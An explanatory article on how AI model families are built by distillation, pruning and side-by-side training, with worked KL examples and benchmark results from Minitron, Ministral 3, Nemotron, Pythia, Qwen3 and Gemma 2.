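# Training a family of AI models in sequence or in parallel: what smaller models inherit from a common teacher

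## What does it mean to train a model family in sequence or in parallel?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer usually releases models in several sizes at once, as a model family. The members of a family, called siblings, share data, training methods or a teacher. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 is a recent family of five. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest sibling works with about 2.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest with 31 billion. The largest takes up 64 gigabytes of memory before compression and the smallest 4.6, which limits the hardware that can run them. Smaller models are also less capable. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the largest scores 85.2 and the smallest 60.0.

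A developer can train the smaller models in a family in sequence or in parallel. In sequential training, the developer derives a smaller model from a larger one that is already trained. In parallel training, the developer trains the models side by side and derives none from another, although all of them may learn from one teacher. Many families mix the two. For instance, a developer may start training every size separately and later use the largest to teach the rest.

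### How a model acquires its abilities

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. All five Gemma 4 models share a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Given some text, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of being next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

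The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a term used here to mean the same as its parameters. Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target. The initialisation is the weights' values when training starts. A developer usually draws these values at random but can also take them from an existing model.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three rounds of pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen3 family: a general round, then a round on about five trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, then a round on long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

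Post-training supplies that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, often written by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Each recorded answer, including any reasoning the model wrote before it, is called a rollout. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, the Qwen team used 3,995 problems with checkable solutions, and 170 training steps raised the largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1. The weakness of reinforcement learning is that it gives little feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a long wrong solution gets a single bad score, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

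### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The modern form goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with having already compressed a group of models into a single small one, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces that earlier work, under the name "model compression", to 2006. Hinton and colleagues added a general way of using the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but this is still far more likely than being mistaken for a carrot. Such ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises that the correct label alone does not.

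Hinton and colleagues first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The large network was trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the smaller one came close to its accuracy without seeing any shifted images. In a second test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number, the network's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

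For language models, the target is the next token. To compare the variants in a toy case, suppose the text so far is "She boiled the kettle and made some" and the whole vocabulary is *tea*, *coffee* and *soup*. The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02.

With hard labels, the student gets only the text that the teacher writes. If the teacher happens to write *tea*, training raises the student's probability of *tea* at this position, and the student gets no sign that *coffee* was nearly as good. This is SFT on a teacher's answers. With soft labels, the student gets all three numbers and training pulls its own three towards them. Write $P$ for the teacher's probabilities and $Q$ for the student's. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions. Forward KL weights every token by the teacher's probability:

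$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Reverse KL weights every token by the student's probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{v}Q(v)\,\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Of two imperfect students, one might spread its probability over many words while the other puts nearly all of it on a single word.

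| | tea | coffee | soup | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | | |
| Broad student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.279 | 0.579 |
| Narrow student | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.515 | 0.314 |

For the broad student, using natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.60 · log(0.60/0.40) + 0.38 · log(0.38/0.30) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.30) = 0.243 + 0.090 − 0.054 = 0.279. Reverse KL is 0.40 · log(0.40/0.60) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.38) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.02) = −0.162 − 0.071 + 0.812 = 0.579. Forward KL is lower for the broad student because the narrow one gives almost no probability to *coffee*, a word the teacher often uses. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student because the broad one writes *soup* three times in ten and the teacher almost never does.

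A student with enough capacity could drive both measures to zero, so the choice between them matters most when the student is much smaller than the teacher, as in a model family. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) warn that forward KL can make a small student assign probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, which leads to invented facts and poor text. Reverse KL tends to produce better individual answers but less varied ones. In their experiments, the better choice depended on the task.

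Hard labels train the student toward the same target as soft labels, but with a noisier signal. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the usual soft-label loss as the sum of the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change, and the forward KL. For the broad student, that is 0.752 + 0.279 = 1.031. If the teacher sampled the next word many thousands of times and the student trained on each sample as a hard label, the student's average loss would also be 1.031. Hard labels are easier to obtain, since any model whose text is available can supply them. Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share, though siblings normally meet both conditions.

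Hinton and colleagues also introduced a temperature, a number $T$ that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. At $T=2$ the teacher's 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 become roughly 0.51, 0.40 and 0.09, so *soup* has more influence on training. The teacher and student use the same temperature while the student trains, and the student returns to $T=1$ afterwards.

It also matters whose text the two models are predicting. If the text comes from the teacher or from a fixed collection, the student only practises continuing text it didn't write. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. Song and Zheng cite a classic result from robotics and control showing that, in the worst case, a small error rate ε per step leads to a total error that grows with εT², where T here is the number of steps.

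On-policy distillation is the remedy. The student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities on that text guide the training. For a prompt $x$ and a student answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}D\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\;Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the part of the answer before position $n$ and $D$ can be either direction of KL. The source of the text and the choice of loss are separate decisions. Thinking Machines use a cheap version of reverse KL that looks only at the token the student actually wrote and rewards it with log P − log Q. If the broad student writes *soup*, the reward is −2.71; if it writes *tea*, +0.41. Every token gets its own mark, as in SFT, and the text is the student's own, as in reinforcement learning.

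Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on something close to a small family, with a teacher of about three billion parameters and three students of 77, 250 and 800 million. All were from Google's T5 series and pretrained on the same data. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation improved on the starting model 2.1 times as much as the older methods did for summaries, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for arithmetic. But the student must already write passable text, so the method cannot start from random weights. Song and Zheng add that even a capable teacher can give bad guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

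### Four ways to build a family of four

Suppose a developer wants a family of models with 1, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, the sizes that *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses as an example.

The most obvious plan is to train the four models independently. Each model starts from its own random initialisation and is pretrained on the same or similar data with the same recipe. The developer trains 109 billion parameters in all. No model depends on another, so the runs can proceed at the same time.

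In direct distillation, the developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model and then uses it to teach the other three, with no model in between. The students can start from random weights and learn from the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining. The developer can also pretrain them without the teacher and use it only in post-training.

In a chain, the 70-billion-parameter model is used to produce the 30-billion one, which is used to produce the 8-billion one, and then the 1-billion one is produced from that. Each step may use distillation alone, or it may begin with pruning, which removes layers or dimensions from a trained model and keeps part of its weights. One argument for a chain is that it keeps each teacher and student close in capacity. This matters because of the capacity gap, the finding that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student when the two differ too much.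 However, errors may accumulate, since the 1-billion model never learns directly from the original.

In joint training, a developer trains models of several sizes in one run, and the models share weights or learn from each other. In Godey and Artzi's nested design, the large model contains the small ones, so the developer trains 70 billion parameters instead of 109 billion.

The words "sequential" and "parallel" are hard to apply to direct distillation. The three students come after their teacher, so the family is sequential with respect to the teacher. Among themselves the students are parallel, because the developer could cancel the 1-billion-parameter model or the 8-billion one without affecting the other. In the documented case of Qwen3, two flagship models, of 235 and 32 billion parameters, went through the full post-training programme and then taught six smaller siblings, of 0.6 to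 30 billion. The students first trained on text that the teachers had written and then on their own text, with a teacher's probabilities as a guide. *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that this took a tenth of the computing hours that the full programme would have taken for each small model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases in a later family for images and text. But the Qwen3 students already had base models of their own, so calling the whole family either "sequential" or "parallel" would mislead.

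A model can serve as a teacher before its own training is finished. When Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, it described a third, larger model, Behemoth, as a teacher that was still in training. The order can also differ between parts of the process. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the weights pass down a chain from 24 to 14 to 8 to 3 billion parameters, while the original 24-billion-parameter model supplies the probabilities for every size during pretraining.

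### What a smaller sibling can inherit

Cases like these are easier to describe by what passes between the models than by the order of the training runs. There are four channels between models, and a family can use several.

A smaller model made by pruning inherits some of the larger model's weights, so further training modifies existing internal mechanisms rather than building them from scratch. A model can also inherit the teacher's probabilities, through soft labels or on-policy distillation. These cover every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens that never appear in the training text, which is too much for a person to read. Training on the teacher's text passes on less information, and a developer can at least read, search and filter that text. It is uncertain how much filtering achieves, because in subliminal learning a student acquires a teacher's trait from data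 that has no visible connection to the trait.

The remaining channel, shared data and training methods, needs no teacher. Two sibling models that pretrain on the same documents and have their answers scored by the same grader will probably come to resemble each other, even if neither generates training data for the other. This channel has several parts, and two models can share any of them without the others, so *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varies initialisation, data order, the collection of documents, model size and architecture separately.

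Shared data can also contain the output of older models. For the first post-training stage of the Qwen3 flagships, the Qwen team used an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write the candidate solutions, and in a later stage they used an older 72-billion-parameter model to score some of the answers. Sibling models trained in separate runs may therefore share a teacher from outside the family.

| Way of building | Weights | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's text | Shared data and methods |
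|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | No | No | Only if a model wrote part of the data | Yes |
| Direct distillation | Only if the students begin as pruned copies | Yes, with soft labels or on-policy | Yes, with hard labels | Usually |
| Chain | Yes, if each step prunes | Yes, from the model one step up or from the original | Possible at each step | Usually |
| Joint training | Yes, in nested designs | Yes, if the largest model teaches the rest during the run | Not needed | Yes |

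Developers have trained released model families in different ways. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made its Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling, which uses both weights and probabilities from larger models. Google trained the Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on a larger teacher's predictions.

A student model can inherit some properties from its teacher without inheriting every property. The same study examined a pattern in how small models internally represent truth across different kinds of statement. Its pre-registered hypothesis was that models share the pattern because they share ancestry. The hypothesis failed because two models trained from scratch without a teacher ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen, above both Llama 3.2 models. Without those two models, the resemblance among the distilled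 ones could easily have been mistaken for inheritance, so a claim of inheritance needs a comparison with models that had no teacher. This result covers only one property in small models, and others may behave differently.

A hereditary trait is a behaviour that a student acquires because its teacher had it. Developers want some of these traits, such as careful reasoning or refusing dangerous requests. Others are faults that nobody noticed in the large model before using it as a teacher.

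We can therefore compare ways of building a family by how good the small models are for a given amount of computing, and by how much of the large model's behaviour, good and bad, they inherit. The best method for capability could well have worse effects on behaviour, because a method that copies the teacher more faithfully may also copy its faults more faithfully. Researchers have measured capability across whole families, with every size on the same tests. But most experiments on behaviour involve one teacher and one student, so researchers mostly have to infer from such pairs what happens to a trait across four siblings or down a chain of three steps.

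## How is a large model cut down into smaller siblings one after another?

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, which badly damages it. The developer repairs most of the damage by retraining the pruned model, usually to match the large model's probabilities, and can then prune it again to make the next sibling.

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is called the hidden dimension. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, whose units process each token separately. The layer adds its results to the numbers in the list. Depth pruning removes whole layers. Width pruning keeps the layers but removes attention heads or feed-forward units, or reduces the hidden dimension.

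### Scoring, cutting and repairing

Mistral and NVIDIA still build on a 2024 recipe from *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. In that paper, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues cut NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B down to models of about 8 and 4 billion parameters, which they named Minitron.

The researchers first scored every part of the large model. They ran 1,024 samples of text through it and recorded the activations, which are the numbers each part produces. Heads, units and hidden dimensions with large activations scored high. The model's loss straight after pruning ranged from 7.18 to 10.55, depending on the formula used to average activations over samples and positions.

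For layers they tried two scores. One removes a layer temporarily and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The other, Block Importance, compares the list of numbers entering layer $i$, written $x_i$, with the list leaving it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i\cdot x_{i+1}}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_{i+1}\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If a layer barely changes the list's direction, the cosine might be 0.98 and the score 0.02, which makes the layer a candidate for removal.

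Computing these scores takes little compute because it only requires running the model. An earlier method, Sheared LLaMA, learned what to cut. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies NVIDIA's recipe to a Polish model, Sheared LLaMA attaches an adjustable mask to each removable part and adds a penalty for every mask that stays on. Training then switches off the parts that the model can best do without. Muralidharan and colleagues avoided learned masks because learning them takes far more memory and data.

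The scores rank the parts, but the developer still has to choose the new model's shape, since a model can reach 8 billion parameters with more layers or with wider ones. The NVIDIA team listed 15 possible shapes for the 8-billion model and 18 for the 4-billion one, retrained each on about 1.8 billion tokens and continued with the best. The brief retraining was necessary because the candidates' ranking kept changing for about the first 300 steps.

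After the team narrowed the 15-billion-parameter model to about 8 billion parameters, the pruned model was almost useless until it was retrained. The KL divergence between parent and child was 6.33, and retraining on 1.8 billion tokens reduced it to 0.37. For a model that started from random weights, the divergence fell only from 12.27 to 2.34, so the inherited weights gave the child a large head start.

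A test on the 4-billion-parameter model showed that the weights alone were not enough. The scores below are for HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. Running the teacher also takes computing time, so training on 100 billion tokens with a teacher takes about as much computation as training on 150 billion without one.

| Starting weights | Target in training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
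|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary text | 150 billion | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Random | Ordinary text | 400 billion | 48.23 | 26.24 |
| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary text | 150 billion | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Pruned from 15B | 15B's probabilities | 100 billion | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from 8B | 15B's probabilities | 100 billion | 52.04 | 42.45 |

A pruned model retrained on ordinary text did no better than guessing on MMLU. When trained to match the parent's probabilities, it recovered part of the parent's knowledge. The team also found that forward KL alone worked better than either reverse KL or a mixture of forward KL and the ordinary next-token loss. Mistral's team later reached the same conclusion about the mixture.

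### How much the method saves

Muralidharan and colleagues reported that each extra model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch. They retrained their 8-billion-parameter model on 94 billion tokens, while NVIDIA had trained its previous model of that size, Nemotron-3 8B, on 3.8 trillion.

The saving for a whole family is much smaller, because the developer still has to train the largest model in full. In units of $10^{17}$ operations, one training step costs 4.4 for the 15-billion model, 2.5 for the 8-billion one and 1.2 for the 4-billion one. If all three train from scratch for the same number of steps, the total is 8.1 per step. With a fortieth of the training for the two smaller models, it becomes

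$$4.4+\frac{2.5}{40}+\frac{1.2}{40}\approx 4.49,$$

which is 1.8 times less. This leaves out the cost of running the teacher, but the retraining is so short that including it would hardly change the ratio.

The reported gain of up to 16 percent on MMLU is relative. The pruned 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 and Nemotron-3 8B scored 54.7, a difference of about nine points. Nemotron-3 belonged to an older generation, so the method explains only part of the gap. The 4-billion-parameter models in the table are a fairer comparison, but only for a small training budget. A model that starts from random weights is still far from fully trained after 150 billion tokens, and developers normally train such models on trillions.

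### One deep cut or several smaller ones

The last two rows of the table compare a chain with a single cut. Going from 15 to 8 to 4 billion parameters gave an MMLU score of 42.45, compared with 37.81 for going straight from 15 to 4. Both models got the same 100 billion tokens in the final step. The chain also required retraining the 8-billion model, which the comparison doesn't count. A developer who wants an 8-billion sibling would do that retraining anyway, but it is extra training for one who only wants the smallest model.

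For the final step of the chain, the original 15-billion-parameter model was a better teacher than the 8-billion-parameter one. The best version of the final model therefore started with weights from the 8-billion-parameter model and was trained to match the original's output probabilities.

Cutting in still finer steps did not help. The team removed 16 layers one at a time, retraining on 1.8 billion tokens after each, and compared this with removing all 16 at once and retraining on the same total number of tokens. The single cut gave a better model, even when the gradual version got almost three times as many tokens. Removing hidden dimensions before heads and feed-forward units was also worse than removing all three at once.

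The size of the total cut may explain the difference. Going from 15 to 4 billion parameters removes 73 percent of the weights. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) found that a single cut tends to work better at lower pruning rates, especially below 80 percent, and repeated cuts at higher ones. It also found that repeated cuts suit transformers, the design behind most language models, which fits NVIDIA's chain but not its layer-by-layer test. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) points out the practical obstacle to many small cuts, which is that every round means retraining billions of parameters. A few large steps therefore look like a reasonable compromise, though NVIDIA's evidence comes from one family, and the team lacked the resources to repeat its runs.

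Gradual pruning can also give a developer many model sizes from a single run. *From Local to Global* (2025) describes a run that cut Llama 2 7B to half its size in 112 small steps and saved the model after each. The quality of the model's predictions changed smoothly with size.

### Ministral 3: three cuts and one teacher

Mistral built the whole Ministral 3 family this way, as described in a January 2026 paper. The parent, Mistral Small 3.1, has 24 billion parameters, and the children have 14, 8 and 3 billion. *Ministral 3* gives separate rules for pruning layers, hidden dimensions and feed-forward units, which the team applied in that order.

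To choose which layers to keep, Mistral divided the length of the vector leaving each layer by the length of the vector entering it, averaged this ratio over a large batch of text, and kept the layers with the highest averages. This can give a different ranking from NVIDIA's cosine score, because a layer that sharply changes the vector's direction but not its length would score high on NVIDIA's measure and only about 1 on Mistral's.

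To shrink the hidden dimension, the team used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, rather than just deleting the weakest entries. This gives a rotation that gathers most of the variation into the first entries of the hidden vector, and the team dropped the rest. The whole model has to use the same rotation because every layer reads from and adds to the same vector.

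For the feed-forward units, the calculation inside each layer is

$$W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_3x\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, the $W$s are tables of weights, SiLU is a simple curve applied to each number, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The expression in the large brackets has one entry per unit. A unit's score is the average absolute value of its entry. Suppose four units score 0.90, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.02, and the smaller model has room for two. The developer keeps the first two and deletes the weights belonging to the others from all three tables. The score takes no account of $W_2$, so it can undervalue a unit with small activations that $W_2$ greatly amplifies.

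The largest child model has 40 layers, a hidden dimension of 5,120 and 16,384 feed-forward units per layer. The middle one has 34 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 14,336 units per layer, and the smallest has 26 layers, a hidden dimension of 3,072 and 9,216 units per layer. All three keep 32 attention heads and use an unchanged copy of the parent's vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers.

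After each cut, the team trained the model on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens in a short-context stage. They then put one copy through a long-context stage, which extended the limit to 262,144 tokens, and released it as the base model. They pruned another copy of the short-context model to start the next size down.

The long-context stage is therefore a side branch. The released 14-billion base model and the 8-billion one both descend from the same short-context model, but the first is not an ancestor of the second. Post-training comes after the long-context stage on each branch, so a bad habit that the 14-billion model acquired in post-training could not pass to the 8-billion model through the weights.

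Each smaller model gets its starting weights by pruning the next larger one, but all three are trained to match the output probabilities of the original 24-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) also prunes repeatedly and keeps the original teacher at every stage. The advantage is that the 8-billion model is not trained to copy the 14-billion model's mistakes. It may still inherit some of them through its starting weights, but training then works against them. All three smaller models are still trained to copy the 24-billion model's mistakes.

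The team went through the training mixture once, pruning the model at intervals, so the 3-billion-parameter model's weights are also shaped by text that only its larger predecessors trained on. The pruned models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

The small models had different teachers in post-training than in pretraining. For the versions that follow instructions, the team used SFT with probabilities from Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model that had proved a worse teacher in pretraining. Each student then generated pairs of answers, a reward model ranked them, and the student was trained to prefer the better one. The reasoning versions started again from the base models, with SFT on written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT made the 3-billion reasoning model long-winded and repetitive, so the team trained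 it with probabilities from another model, Magistral Small 1.2.

### What each cut kept and lost

The Ministral paper compares the parent and the three smaller base models on the same tests, before the smaller models are post-trained. The last column below gives the 3-billion-parameter model's score as a share of the parent's.

| Test | 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B | Kept at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
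| MMLU (broad exam) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 92% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 89% |
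| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

The first cut removed about 42 percent of the parameters and lowered scores by 1.6 points on MMLU and 4.4 on TriviaQA. The second removed a similar share, and scores fell by 3.3 and 6.8 points. The third lowered them by 5.4 and 8.9 points, but it also removed a larger share of the parameters. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512* lists the smallest model's language part at 3.4 billion parameters, which means this step removed more than half.

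Factual recall fell much faster than mathematics. It also fell faster than MMLU scores, partly because MMLU is multiple choice. A model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer unaided, and guessing alone earns 25 points. But the gap between TriviaQA and MATH is too large to be explained by format. A likely reason is that facts have to be stored more or less one by one, and a smaller model has less room for them, while a method for solving equations is stored once and works on thousands of problems. Retraining probably widens the gap, since mathematical methods come up constantly in the data, while a given obscure fact may come up rarely or never. Mistral's team did not test this explanation.

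Other families lose facts at a similar rate. In Mistral's tests, TriviaQA scores fell by 15.7 points between the 14B and 3B Ministral models, by 17.3 between Qwen3's 14B and 4B models, and by 14.8 between Gemma 3's 12B and 4B models. This suggests that models lose facts mainly because they are smaller, and that pruning has little to do with it. On MATH, however, Ministral lost only 7.5 points, while Qwen3 lost 21.5 and Gemma 3 lost 19.3.

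All three Ministral children beat their parent on MATH, which pruning alone can't explain. After the cuts, the children received further training that the parent did not. The teacher may also have contributed. When the team tried a post-trained version of the 24-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the student's mathematics improved strongly and its factual knowledge hardly changed. Separating these effects would require training the full 24-billion-parameter model on the same extra data, and the paper reports no such run. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* includes a similar comparison, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Most of the gap between student and teacher in that comparison came from the change in training data rather than from compression.

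The older Minitron results support the idea that retraining rebuilds reasoning after the cut. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minitron model slightly beat its parent, with 51.3 against 48.5. The 4-billion model scored 24.1, about half of the parent's result, although it kept 88 percent of the parent's MMLU score. So knowledge does not always fall faster than reasoning. Each Minitron model was retrained on 94 billion tokens, while the Ministral models had at least ten times as many, so reasoning may suffer more than knowledge when the retraining run is short.

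The MathVista result is harder to explain. The 3-billion model kept less than half of the parent's score, even though it did well on MATH and on MMMU, which also uses images. All sizes have the same vision encoder, so it cannot be the cause. The team trained a new connection between the encoder and the language model for each size, and the cause may be that connection or the smaller language models.

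Benchmarks like these may also miss damage that matters in use. *SKIM* (2026) examined pruned models that act as agents, for example by calling other software. Many such systems force outputs into a valid format. Even after distillation, most of the remaining errors were well-formed calls with the wrong content, which are harder to notice than malformed calls.

### Nemotron: a new teacher at each step

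NVIDIA cut a 12-billion-parameter model down to 9 billion parameters, and then to 4 billion. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the team made the first cut because the original model's weights took up 22.9 gibibytes and they wanted to run it on a graphics card with 22 gibibytes of memory. The second cut produced *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026).

| | 12B | 9B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 62 | 56 | 42 |
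| Hidden dimension | 5,120 | 4,480 | 3,136 |
| Feed-forward units | 20,480 | 15,680 | 12,544 |
| Mamba heads | 128 | 128 | 96 |

Most of these models' layers are feed-forward or Mamba layers. Mamba is an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text. For the first cut, NVIDIA's team chose the depth before the width. After a short distillation, versions with 52, 54 and 56 layers averaged 44.9, 47.4 and 51.5 on reasoning tests, so the team settled on 56 layers. They distilled this model on 60 billion tokens, narrowed it, and distilled it again on about 76 billion. They kept all the Mamba heads because a candidate with fewer heads scored 59.1, while one of almost the same size that kept them all scored 63.0.

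For the second cut, a small extra network called a router, trained together with the model, set how much of each kind of part to remove. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) had designed the router in *Nemotron Elastic* to produce models of several sizes in one run, but here it had a single target size. The 4-billion-parameter model then trained on 63 billion tokens of shorter text and 150 billion of longer text.

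This chain differs from Mistral's in two ways that affect what a small model can inherit. First, the 4-billion model's teacher was the 9-billion model, a pruned copy of the 12-billion original, rather than the original itself. Second, NVIDIA pruned models that had already been through post-training, while Mistral pruned base models, so habits from the 12-billion model's post-training could pass down through both the weights and the teacher's output probabilities. The later models' own post-training could have weakened or replaced those habits.

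The scores fit the pattern in Ministral. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 76.3, and NVIDIA reports 78.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, the score fell from 64.5 to 53.2. The smaller model's extra post-training included mathematics, so the mathematics result does not show that pruning preserved the skill.

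Public descriptions do not always make such ancestry clear. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral's release announcement, presents the three Ministral sizes without mentioning that they are pruned from an older model. In the model card for a compressed version of its 4-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA describes the model as "trained from scratch" and, a few lines later, as compressed from the 9-billion-parameter one. To find out whether two siblings share weights, readers have to look for a technical paper, which many models do not have.

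## How are siblings trained side by side?

Siblings trained side by side can be closely related even though the developer does not cut one model out of another. They may share data or a teacher, and in joint training they may share weights.

### Independent runs on shared data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia family so that scientists could compare models of different sizes under controlled conditions. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, with the same vocabulary and about two million tokens per step. The team saved each model at 154 points during training, so researchers can compare two siblings that have processed exactly the same text.

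The siblings could not start from the same weights because their shapes differ. The smallest has 6 layers and a hidden dimension of 512, while the largest has 36 layers and a hidden dimension of 5,120, so most weights in the large model have no counterpart in the small one. The team could use the same rule to draw random initial values, but the values had to differ. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights during training, was about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

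Even without a teacher, shared data can give siblings a common behaviour. Biderman and colleagues went back to a late point in training, changed most masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and trained models again from there. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a test of it. But siblings can also respond differently to the same data. From about 65,000 steps onward, nearly halfway through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose key terms were common in the data, while smaller models mostly did not. The order of the text seems to matter less, at least for memorisation, since a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether a model memorised it.

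To see how much shared data leaves to chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, of 14 to 410 million parameters. They changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Copies of the same size reached nearly the same accuracy, apart from two unstable runs. The researchers then checked whether the copies gave the same answers, using Cohen's kappa:

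$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. With four options per question and chance agreement of 0.25, this means the two models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. So two models with the same size, data and score can disagree on more than a third of a test. These models are very small and guess often. Larger ones would probably agree more, if only because they get more answers right.

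Commercial developers keep fewer things constant between siblings. The Qwen team pretrained all its Qwen3 base models on the same collection of 36 trillion tokens but chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team used older Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of those tokens, including textbooks, questions and answers, and code. The Qwen3 siblings had therefore all learned partly, if indirectly, from the same older models even before post-training.

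### Direct distillation from one teacher

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a family of models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google trained the largest in the ordinary way, on 13 trillion tokens. The 9-billion model, trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the 2-billion model, trained on 2 trillion, learned from a larger model's probabilities during pretraining. For models this small, those amounts are more than 50 times what the theory of the time recommended for using computing power efficiently. The team thought that learning from these probabilities, known as soft labels, would let a small model get more out of each token.

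To test this, the team trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens. The one trained ordinarily averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7. Distillation also improved perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better. It fell from 23 to 21 for a model with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 with a billion. Both methods used the same number of tokens, but distillation took more computing because the teacher also had to process the text.

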